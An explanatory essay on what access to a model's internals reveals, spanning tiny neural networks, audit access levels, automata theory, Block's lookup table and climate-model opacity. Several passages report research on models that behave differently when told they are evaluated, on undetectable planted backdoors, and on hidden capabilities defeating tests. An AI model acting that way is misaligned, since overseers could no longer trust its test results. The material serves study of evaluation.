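# Black-box and white-box knowledge of models: what access to internals does and does not tell us

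## Access, behaviour and opacity: the terms of the question

A model is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, such as a formula that scores loan applicants, a simulation of the climate, or a neural network that writes text. An investigator can study a model from outside, by supplying inputs and recording outputs, or from inside, by reading its code and numbers and following the computation. A black box is a system known only from outside, a phrase that spread from radar work during the Second World War. A white box is a system whose working parts are open to inspection. Being able to inspect a neural network's parts usually does not explain how it works. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, remark that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The question is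 therefore what someone with access to the inside of a model can know that testing could not have told them.

### A network of ten numbers

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check AI systems by reasoning from their internals, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small neural networks. One of them takes two numbers, one after the other, and outputs the position of the smaller. It has two neurons and ten fixed numbers. The researchers also built a version by hand in which all ten are 1 or −1, so that a reader can work through it on paper.

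A tester who enters 3 and then 5 gets the answer "first", and entering 5 and then 3 gives "second". After a few hundred pairs, the tester will reasonably conclude that the network finds the smaller number.

Someone with the ten numbers can follow what the two neurons, A and B, compute. Each neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. When the 3 arrives, A receives 3 and B receives −3, so A holds 3 and B holds 0. When the 5 arrives, A's new total is 5 minus A's old value plus B's old value, which is 2. B's total is the opposite, −2, which becomes 0. The score for "first" is A minus B, or 2, and the score for "second" is B minus A, or −2. The higher score wins. Algebra shows that for any inputs, A ends up holding the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and B the amount by which the first exceeds the second. The network is therefore right on every pair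 except an exact tie, and no amount of testing alone could have established this for every pair.

The trained version gets about 1 in 13,000 random pairs wrong. Training automatically adjusts a network's numbers until its errors on examples become rare, but rare errors are easy to miss. A tester who tries a thousand pairs has roughly a 93 per cent chance of seeing none. ARC derived the error rate from the network's ten numbers. For any pair, the network in effect compares a multiple of one input with a multiple of the other. When the inputs are nearly equal, the two multipliers should be identical, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The errors therefore all lie in a thin wedge of near-ties, which takes up 1/(2π × 2,048) of the possible pairs, or about 1 in 13,000. Estimating the rate as precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

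The ten fixed numbers are the network's *weights*, which stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the values that the network computes for one particular input. For 3 and 5, they are first (3, 0) and then (2, 0). A large language model has billions of weights, but the distinction is the same. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an internal part, made to see its effect. Setting A to zero at the last step for the inputs 3 and 5 makes both scores zero, which leaves no answer. The same intervention for 5 and 3 changes nothing, because A was already zero. Knowing a *mechanism* means knowing its parts and steps, and what would happen if one of them were different.

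A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. If a network outputs "first" or "second" to say which of two numbers is larger, a probe on its final activations would easily learn to detect that the second number is larger. It would just as easily learn to detect that the numbers differ by more than 1, although the network's choice does not depend on the size of the gap. So a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

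In bigger networks a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of analysis. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations as a short list of features, and a person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. For 3 and 5, it might turn (2, 0) into one feature of strength 2, which the labeller might call "second number larger". The label is a hypothesis. Someone who had looked only at pairs beginning with 3 might have written "second number above 3". A *circuit* is a part of a network to which an investigator attributes a particular task. For example, an investigator might call neuron A and its connections a circuit for detecting a rise.

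### Levels of access

The usual scheme for classifying access to a model comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted it to AI systems and added a category for information about how a developer made and used a model.

| Access | What the investigator can reach | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the investigator's choice, and the outputs | Test sets; hand-written attacks; automated search for bad outputs; attacks developed on another model and carried over |
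| Grey-box | Some internals as well, such as output probabilities or some activations | The same, with searches that the probabilities guide |
| White-box | Everything inside, to read, run and alter | Attacks that use gradients; changes to activations; study of mechanisms; further training |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own tests | Review of data and methods; tests aimed at what the developer left out |

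Gradients measure how much an output would change if each input or weight changed slightly, so an attacker can use them to guide a search. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate form of access, in which an outsider can run any procedure on the internals through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

On the two-neuron network, a black-box tester sees the output "first", and a grey-box tester might also see the scores, 2 and −2, which show how close the call was. If the grey-box tester also knows that the network compares fixed multiples of its inputs, two well-chosen queries are enough to calculate the multipliers and expose the flaw. Without that knowledge, the scores are only more data. Outside-the-box information, such as the designers' records, can show what the network was meant to do. ARC trained it to find the *second-largest* number in a sequence, but with two numbers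 the second-largest is also the smallest, so neither the outputs nor the weights can show which of the two tasks the designers had in mind.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about the model, and evaluation time as separate scales. They report that outside evaluators of the most capable models often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning alongside its answers. Time is also short. Evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

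Authors use these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count further training on an evaluator's own data as white-box work, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) apply "grey-box" to someone who has a deployed system's logs, prompts and stored documents but sees none of the model's internals. The scheme above classes this as outside-the-box information. Which explanations an investigator can rule out depends on their access. In the paper's example, a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs for a corrupted document or a malicious prompt, and the company that made the model can check whether poisoned training data is to blame. A regulator who has only the outputs must infer the cause from behaviour, and can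 report it with much less confidence.

### Access, understanding and justification

Opacity is relative to a person, as the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition makes explicit, and it has more than one source. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three, using examples that include spam filters and credit scores. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret, the people it affects may lack the training to read it, or the opacity may come from the character of machine learning and the scale at which it works. Disclosure removes the secrecy and education helps with the lack of training, but neither does much about scale, which prevents even experts with full access from understanding the algorithm.

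Size becomes an obstacle to understanding even in very small networks. Another of ARC's networks has 16 neurons and 432 weights, takes ten numbers, and gives the position of the second-largest correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. Anyone can download the weights. The researchers found that one neuron approximately holds the largest number before the latest, another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, and three more hold related quantities. Most of the remaining eleven are too densely connected to be interpreted in the same way. From the part they understood, the researchers designed a network of 22 neurons that reaches 99 per cent, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design, so a mechanism that can perform the task is not necessarily the one the trained network uses. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* (2026), Thomas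 Fel, who studies vision models, speaks of a glass box: "We can see it, we just don’t know what it means yet."

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. ARC has a stricter standard, surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much investigators must look up in the weights because they could not have deduced it. For the trained two-neuron network, the total was about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the multipliers in four regions of the input, and 22 for finding them almost equal in two others. Training plausibly had to fix about that many bits to make the network so accurate, so little remains to explain. A region-by-region description of a deep network could be free of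 mistakes and still fail this standard, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the description would soon be far longer than the weights.

A person can rely on a model's output without access to its internals or an understanding of how it works, provided they have the right kind of evidence. Suppose a tester runs the trained two-neuron network on a million random pairs and counts about 77 errors. The tester has good grounds for trusting it on pairs drawn in the same way, even without knowing what a neuron is. Those grounds are the network's *reliability*, its tendency to give correct results under stated conditions. Reliability can vary greatly with the conditions. The weights imply that the network will be wrong about half the time on pairs that differ by less than one part in 5,000, such as two good instruments might produce when they measure the same thing. Someone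 who had worked through the arithmetic would know this beforehand and would trust the network less than the tester does. Understanding the network doesn't, however, show that its inputs are accurate. If one of the instruments is faulty, even a perfect comparison of the readings is a bad guide to which quantity is smaller.

### Four questions

The value of access depends on what the investigator wants to find out, such as what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without additional assumptions. Testing can reveal a failure but cannot show that there are none, whereas examining internals might. Their example is a language model that may be flattering users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had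 claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any list of well-behaved answers. The same inference is exact in the hand-built network, where the pairs 3, 5 and 103, 105 produce identical final activations, so nothing computed from those activations can depend on how large the numbers were. The inference is weaker for a language model, because a classifier may fail to find information that is present in a more complicated form.

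ARC also wants an alternative to tests because a highly intelligent system may not fall for a staged temptation. Its researchers are trying to calculate behaviour directly from weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate the chance of events too rare for sampling to catch with a similar amount of computation. But these networks had random weights, and the method does not yet work on trained ones. Depth is also a difficulty. ARC set up a public contest to improve on the method, using networks 32 layers deep. *predicting a network without running*, by the entrant jamesrahenry, reports that formulas based on the weights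 alone performed worse there than carefully chosen samples.

Another investigator may want to know why a model behaves as it does. A refused loan applicant is owed a reason, for example, and an engineer needs one to repair a fault. An investigator without access to the model's internals can vary the inputs and see how the output changes, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that explanations obtained this way often misidentify the causes. Asking a language model to explain itself is also unreliable, because the reasons it gives tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

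Doctors, courts and regulators must decide whether to trust a model before anyone fully understands how it works, and people who audit AI systems disagree about whether that decision requires access to the model's internals. A scientist may also want to learn about the world from the model. Sharkey and colleagues reason that if a network outperforms every tool that people have designed for a scientific problem, such as predicting the shape of a protein, it must represent something that people do not yet know. A biologist who has only the predicted shapes can use them in the laboratory but may still be unable to say what new knowledge the network represents.

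## Sealed automata: what input and output can settle

For simple machines, we know exactly how much testing alone can settle, and most of the answer comes from two works published in 1956. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to the black box. The American mathematician Edward Moore proved theorems about thought experiments on sealed automata in "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines".

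### The record of a sealed box

Ashby traces the problem to electrical engineering, where someone might have to decide, without breaking the seal, whether a secret and faulty bomb-sight was worth repairing. The engineer's tests produce a list of what went in and what came out at each moment. Everything the engineer can know about the box comes from rearranging that list, "all that, and nothing more". If the engineer knows nothing about the box at the start, setting its switches by throws of a die is as defensible as any other plan.

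An investigator can learn a good deal about a sealed box by rearranging the record of its inputs and outputs. In Ashby's worked example, a box has two switch settings and four possible readings, and an engineer records it 17 times. Sorting the record shows that the same setting and reading always lead to the same next reading, so the engineer can write the box's behaviour as a table. One cell of the table stays empty because the engineer never learns what the box would have done from the reading g with the other setting. The reading g occurred only at the start, and no combination in the table leads back to it. Ashby's more drastic example of a state the investigator cannot return to is an enemy mine that explodes while someone is studying it. A neural network with fixed weights is easier to study in this respect, because an investigator can restart it from the same condition any number of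 times.

A box may also seem erratic because the readings leave something out. Ashby describes a pendulum that is released at 30 degrees, reaches 10 degrees a quarter of a second later, and reaches −24 degrees a quarter of a second after that. Yet a pendulum released from rest at 10 degrees moves only to 3 degrees in the same time. The pendulum's position and velocity together determine what comes next, but its position alone does not. A machine's *state* is whatever in its past still affects its future, and a sealed machine's outputs may not show it directly.

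### Moore's theorem

A *finite-state machine* has a finite number of states, inputs and outputs. Its present state and input determine its next state, and its present state alone determines its output. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, some machines that behave differently would have given the same results.

For any finite experiment on a sealed machine, it is easy to construct a different machine that would have produced the same results. If the experiment lasted 1,000 steps, the new machine could be a copy of the original with an added counter that makes it give different outputs after step 1,000. Testing several fresh copies does not help, since the change only has to come after the longest run.

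But the counter needs about a thousand states for every state of the original, so a tester who can restart the machine and knows that it has at most n states can rule such impostors out. Two candidate machines with n states each have 2n states between them. These states can be grouped by the output they give now, then by the outputs they would give after one more input, then after two, and so on. If lengthening the test by one input splits no group, no longer test will split one either. Since 2n states can form at most 2n groups, two machines that differ at all must differ on some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs. Trying every such sequence therefore determines the machine's behaviour on all longer ones. Moore's version needs no restart, but it requires that the machine can get from every state to every other, which the exploding mine cannot.

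Knowing the bound on the number of states makes the task finite, but it can still be long. With two possible inputs, the tester needs about half a million sequences for ten states and more than 10^29 for fifty.

### A lock and two counters

A combination lock shows that even a small machine can take many trials to work out from the outside. Suppose the lock takes k digits and then either opens or resets. It needs only 2k states: k to keep its place while every digit so far is right, k − 1 to keep its place after a mistake, and one for being open. A four-digit lock has eight states, but even a tester who knows the design must try, on average, about 5,000 of the 10,000 possible codes to open it. A ten-digit lock has twenty states and ten billion codes. The tester may need as many as 10^k trials, whereas someone who takes the back off can read the code from the wheels in one look. Moore used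 machines of this kind to show that very long experiments are sometimes unavoidable.

A box receives 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Machine P does this with two states, E and O. A 1 switches it to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is. Machine Q counts the 1s from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0, reporting "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3.

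| Input | Report of both machines | State of P | State of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | even | E | 0 |
| 1 | odd | O | 1 |
| 0 | odd | O | 1 |
| 1 | even | E | 2 |
| 1 | odd | O | 3 |
| 1 | even | E | 0 |

The reports are the same for every possible sequence, because subtracting fours from a number never changes whether it is even. No experiment, however long, can show which machine is in the box. A tester can recover at most the smallest machine with this behaviour, which is P. Ashby makes the same point about electrical relays, citing Claude Shannon's proof that an unlimited number of different networks can produce any given behaviour.

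The difference between P and Q matters to anyone who has to repair or change the box. Suppose a fault stops the machine from returning to its starting state, so it stays where it is. P then gives a wrong report at the second 1, and Q at the fourth. If the owner wants a lamp that lights on every fourth 1, an engineer can wire one to Q but would have to rebuild P.

The tester of the lock does not know what the box does on untried inputs, but could find out with enough time. The tester of the counters may know everything the box will ever report and still not know how it works, and more testing cannot settle that.

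### What a clean record supports

Statistics can bound a machine's failure rate even when a tester cannot try every input. If a machine fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops below 5 per cent once p is larger than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure put the rate below about 0.3 per cent. To put it below 1 in 13,000, the error rate of ARC's two-neuron network, a tester would need about 39,000 trials without a failure.

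The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If 3,000 random codes have failed to open a lock, the tester can conclude that a random code opens it less than about one time in a thousand, but a thief who has found the code will open it every time. The bound extends to other conditions only if the tester can limit how much they differ from the tests. If n tests produce no failures and no input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is below about 3c/n. No such c exists if the inputs in use include one that could never have come up in the tests.

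*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to whether a language model's good behaviour in tests shows that it is aligned, meaning that it follows its developers' intended aims in general. The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions, that the model's behaviour can depend on signs that a test is under way, and that two possible models exist that behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. No test confined to those interactions can then tell the two models apart. The third assumption already contains almost the whole conclusion, so the theorem is close to a restatement of Moore's for systems that act partly at random. Evidence is needed to show whether real models come in such pairs.

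Santos-Grueiro offers a simulation and a small trained example. In the simulation, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava, and every test layout has blue guardrails. One agent is always careful to avoid the lava, while another is careful only when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. When guardrails appeared only half the time, the failure rates were 0.024 and 48.381 per cent. There were enough test runs to put a tight bound on each agent's failure rate, but only for layouts with guardrails.

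Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced real use. It did so every time on new prompts. When the announcements were reworded, it gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. Ordinary training can therefore make a model behave differently when told it is being evaluated, though in this case the behaviour depended on the exact wording. The example doesn't show how often models learn to do this without anyone intending it, although some language models do recognise tests.

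The same work has a more useful result, a limit on how far behaviour in use can differ from behaviour in tests. Suppose that test and use are equally likely beforehand, and that a model's observations carry I nats of information about which one it is in (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The probability of any given behaviour can then differ between the two by at most √(2I). If nothing gives the test away, each behaviour is equally likely in both. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference below one in a thousand would require I to be less than a millionth of a nat. To measure I, an evaluator would have to know everything that the model might notice.

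### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took the gap between behaviour and mechanism to an extreme. He argued against the view that to be intelligent is to be capable of replying sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view was inspired by Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

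Block imagines a team that lists every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's contributions make sense. The list is enormous but finite. To keep the replies consistent, the team might use the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A very simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine responds sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He claims only that some ways of producing the behaviour, such as looking it up, rule intelligence out. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds processed information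 very differently from ours.

Block rejects the reply that every programmed machine merely displays the intelligence of its programmers. He argues that a machine that learned and solved problems by general methods would have intelligence of its own, whereas if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun in answer to that exact conversation. He compares the lookup machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess.

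Another reply is that the machine only passes tests of a fixed length. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A third reply changes the definition of intelligence to require that a system produce its responses without an exponentially growing search. Block thinks this concedes the argument, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system.

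The most serious objection is the machine's size. By Block's rough figures, there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and about a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. Block replies that he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber asks how long a test such a machine could pass under the laws of nature, and derives a limit from the age of the universe. Even Block's smaller machine, which stores one reply to each possible series of remarks, would need 10^90 replies for the judge's sixth remark if 10^15 remarks were possible at each turn. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

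In a shorter article, Shieber argues that a Turing test can therefore reveal the extra conditions that critics such as Block demand, if one accepts statistical evidence in place of logical proof. A machine of ordinary size that keeps replying sensibly to freely chosen remarks cannot be looking up all its replies. A limit on size makes behaviour evidence about mechanism because it excludes mechanisms that would not fit, and knowing how many states a sealed machine has helps a tester in the same way. A size limit excludes giant tables more easily than it decides between compact rivals. To rule out Q, a tester would have to know that the box has room for fewer than four states.

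### When behaviour fixes the weights

For some neural networks, complete input-output behaviour determines the internals. In 1994 the mathematician Charles Fefferman studied a standard type of network with smooth S-shaped neurons. He proved that if two such networks give the same output for every input, then apart from special cases they have the same layers, number of neurons and weights, up to trivial symmetries such as reordering the neurons in a layer.

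David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in 2020 how to recover many networks of the kind used in ARC's two-neuron example, in which a neuron replaces a negative total with zero. The output of such a network is made up of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease lies where some neuron's total crosses zero, so its position reveals that neuron's weights, up to an overall scale. The scale can't be recovered because doubling all the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The creases of first-layer neurons are straight, while those of later neurons bend where they meet the creases of earlier ones, which shows how the layers are connected.

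These results are compatible with the example of P and Q because they exclude redundant designs from the start. For instance, if two neurons in a network do exactly the same job, no tester can work out how they divide it. Fefferman's special cases cover such networks. As with Moore's machines, behaviour identifies the mechanism once the investigator has narrowed the candidates by other means.

A tester with few queries gains little from these results. Fefferman's theorem assumes that the tester knows the exact output at every input. Rolnick and Kording's method needs only a finite number of queries, but it has to locate the creases, and a neuron active only in one small region leaves no crease anywhere else. Finding that region can be as hard as guessing the combination to a lock. Testing a language model through its text is harder still, because the tester can't change a word by a small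 amount, and text output hides the small numerical changes that would reveal a crease. Even recovering every weight would only give the tester white-box access, and a fully visible network can still have several rival explanations.

### Finding nothing

An evaluator may want to establish that a model lacks an ability, such as helping with a weapon. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes any system by the inputs it can tell apart, and assumes that its replies depend on nothing else. The system keeps no memory between questions, and any random number it uses counts as part of the input.

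The two counters fit this description if each complete sequence counts as one question. Q distinguishes a sequence of two 1s from a sequence of four, and P does not. Q can always answer as P would by ignoring the difference. But if an examiner asks for the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by four, P gives the same answer for both sequences, so it must get at least one wrong. A system can therefore pass for one that draws coarser distinctions, but it can't pass for a finer one if the examiner tries both inputs in a pair that it confuses. Passing a suitable test shows that a system draws at least the distinctions the test requires, but failing shows that it lacks one of them only if the system would have passed had it been able to.

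Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on a model's failures in tests must assume that the model was cooperating. The proof shows that some way of replying would imitate the weaker system perfectly, but it leaves open whether an actual model could work out what that system would say. The proof also concerns distinguishing between inputs, which is necessary but not sufficient for an ability. For example, a program that copies its input back distinguishes every input from every other but can do nothing else.

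Looking inside the model does not automatically supply the missing evidence. Suppose that Q stores its count as two binary digits, so that its four states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A probe that reads only the last digit gives 0 for both 00 and 10, so an investigator might conclude that the machine does not distinguish two 1s from four, even though the first digit differs. Mahran proves that, in general, different readings from a probe show that the representations differ, but identical readings show that they are the same only if the probe loses no information about what it reads. Anyone can check both digits of Q, but in a large network an investigator has to choose what to look for, and failing to find a feature does not show that it is absent.

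Even unrestricted inspection can fail in the worst case. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of network can plant a flaw that no one can feasibly find by examining the weights.

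## Climate simulations: readable code, unexplained results

When a climate model's simulated climate comes out too warm, its makers often cannot say which part of the model is responsible, even though they wrote it line by line in code that their colleagues can read. Unlike someone who plants a flaw in a network, they are not trying to hide flaws.

### A planet in boxes

A *general circulation model* divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of boxes. It uses physical laws, such as the equations of fluid motion, to calculate how much mass and energy passes between neighbouring boxes in a short interval, then repeats this for the next interval. Such a model has several million lines of code, according to *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020).

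Most clouds are far smaller than a box, so the model cannot simulate them individually. Modellers instead write a *parameterisation*, a sub-model that estimates the combined effect of the clouds in a box from conditions such as its temperature and humidity. Carbon Brief's *How artificial intelligence is fast becoming a key tool for climate science* gives plant physiology as another process that modellers have to approximate from observations.

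Parameterisations contain numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain. Modellers *tune* these numbers, adjusting them until the whole model agrees better with observations, and this can introduce a second error that offsets the first. The Earth receives an average of about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects about 100 of them. Suppose that the ice in a model reflects 2 watts too few. If modellers tune the clouds until the total matches satellite measurements, the clouds will reflect 2 watts too many. The total will be right, but the model will have two errors. If another team later corrects the ice, the total will be wrong by 2 watts, about half the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and the correction will seem to have made the model worse.

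### Too many steps to follow

In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Paul Humphreys called many simulations opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps between the start and the result. His 2009 paper *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* gave the definition that most later authors use. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, every element of the process that matters for knowing the result. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

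Suppose a climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes 100 kilometres wide, stacked in 50 layers, and updates each box every simulated half-hour. Simulating a century will take about 4.5 trillion updates. One person could read the program's three million lines of code in about four working years, at ten seconds a line, but checking one update a second without a break would take about 140,000 years. The run is therefore essentially opaque to every human being, even those who have read the code and understand it.

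Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* explains why opacity is relative to a person. People differ in what they know and in what they want from a model, so a detail that matters to someone repairing the sea-ice code may not matter to someone who uses the rainfall projections. People also share limits on how much information they can handle. Humphreys considered the possibility of a science that AI systems could follow but people could not.

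*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how Gaspard de Prony organised a large team of human calculators in revolutionary France to produce mathematical tables for the new decimal system. Each calculator needed to understand only one step, but a leading mathematician could survey the whole process and check any part of it. Nobody can do this with a climate model. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that no single scientist fully knows how a current model's developers designed, tuned and tested it. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the case of a modeller who knows the ocean code thoroughly and the cloud code hardly at all.

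In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel notes that anyone can in principle trace any program line by line, but that a complete trace may not reveal how the steps work together or how much each one contributes. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, also finds Humphreys's definition too narrow, and ties opacity to how hard it is to know and understand why a result arises. Eric Winsberg, quoted in Doboszewski and Elder's *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), calls climate models opaque in this wider sense because modellers do not always understand which features account for a model's successes and failures.

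### Which part is to blame

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that it is extremely difficult or even impossible for modellers to tell how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole model. They call this missing ability *analytic understanding*.

One obstacle is that the sub-models interact throughout a run. The clouds alter the temperature, which alters the winds, which bring different air back to the clouds, so nobody can calculate the effect of each sub-model separately and add up the results. Modellers also design and test each new sub-model inside a model that already contains particular versions of all the others. When something fails, they may add a *kludge*, a fix that has no theoretical justification but makes the program run acceptably. Later parts come to depend on the kludge,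 which makes it difficult to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that climate models face a severe form of *confirmation holism*, meaning that observations support or count against the model as a whole and not its parts. In the example of the ice and the clouds, the correct total is no evidence that either sub-model is right.

They also cite attempts to compare models. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, 31 groups ran their models with the same sea temperatures and sea ice. One early aim was to trace differences in the results to particular sub-models. The project's reviewers acknowledged that they could not explain some of the errors, and later projects postponed this aim or largely dropped it.

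O'Loughlin replies that this record is poor evidence about single models. The models in the project differed in many ways, and each group knew little about how the others had tuned theirs, so diagnosis would have been hard even if every group had understood its own model perfectly. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law" of climate modelling, that anyone tracing cause and effect should make only one change at a time. A group can follow this rule when working on its own model, but the 31 groups could not follow it because they were comparing finished models.

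The method has worked at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Modellers there found that their model ran too warm when they gave it new data on emissions of greenhouse gases and aerosols, the fine particles on which cloud droplets form. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to the components that produce clouds, which respond to aerosols. In *Fixing High ECS Models*, Castillo Brache (2022) uses models of this generation to test Lenhard and Winsberg's argument, since several of them gave values outside the accepted range for the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide.

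Some diagnoses do not require the code. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 models from the intercomparison project and found that some implied that the ocean carried heat northwards across much of the Southern Hemisphere, when it should carry heat towards the South Pole. They suspected that the clouds were the cause, and when they repeated the calculation with the clouds' effect on radiation corrected from observations, the heat flowed towards the pole. They worked from their knowledge of the physics and from quantities the models had recorded, such as the radiation reaching the sea surface, which is closer to grey-box than to white-box access.

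Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that neither team measured how *much* the clouds contributed. O'Loughlin objects that the same could be said of any diagnosis, and a small calculation supports him. Suppose that a model has no error with its old clouds and old emissions data, is 0.1 degrees too warm if the modellers change either one, and is 0.8 degrees too warm if they change both. The new clouds then add 0.1 degrees with the old emissions data and 0.7 degrees with the new data. Their share of the error has no single correct value, even though the modellers know the result in all four cases. For twenty components with two versions each, there are more than a million combinations to run. The team that needed only 300 runs could rely on physics to decide which ones were worth trying. So Lenhard and Winsberg are right that modellers can't completely divide credit and blame among a model's components,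 but modellers can find and repair a fault without doing so.

There is also disagreement about how much of the difficulty is avoidable. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes it to poor software engineering, not to human limits. Good engineering could remove kludges and record the reason for each part, and O'Loughlin notes that modellers sometimes rewrite large parts of a model. But even in the best-written model, clouds and winds would affect each other, because they do so in the atmosphere.

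### Algorithm, code and run

Humphreys concluded in 2004 that where opacity is unavoidable, scientists must stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Other philosophers hold that a method's reliability can justify belief in its results. Creel thinks it is too early to give up on transparency. She distinguishes three kinds so that scientists can pursue the one a task requires.

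*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Kludges reduce it because they may make a climate model compute something slightly different from its tidy published description. Creel says that a technique called LIME provides some functional transparency for machine learning. LIME varies the input around one case, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula to them. The result might show that a diagnostic program answered "flu" because of sneezing and a headache without fatigue. A doctor could then notice if the program was relying on an absurd symptom. But LIME needs only black-box access, and Creel accepts that the program never uses the simple formula. The formula describes only how the program behaves near one patient, so it provides much less than knowledge of the algorithm.

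*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, calculated the same quantity with two standard programs, CLASS and CAMB. The results disagreed, and while looking for the cause the team found coding errors that the field had not known about, including inaccurate numerical integration. Although the code was readable, the errors went unnoticed until the team compared the outputs. The team then needed the code to find and correct them. The comparison would not have revealed a mistake that both programs shared.

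*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, with a particular machine and data. Telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons are exposed to cosmic rays, which can flip a stored 0 to a 1 and corrupt the measurements. Someone who fully understood the algorithm and the code could still miss the fault, because it is in neither. Balloon teams therefore use circuits that detect and repair such flips. Biased data raise a similar problem, because the code does not show how the data were collected.

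Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. This counts against Humphreys's hope that breaking a simulation into acceptable steps would also let people understand the whole.

### Parts that nobody wrote

Some researchers now replace parameterisations with neural networks. In 2018 Stephan Rasp and colleagues trained a network to replace a climate model's treatment of clouds, using examples from a finer and much slower physical model. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, report that the network was very accurate on test cases but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in training. This is a serious weakness in a model meant to predict warming.

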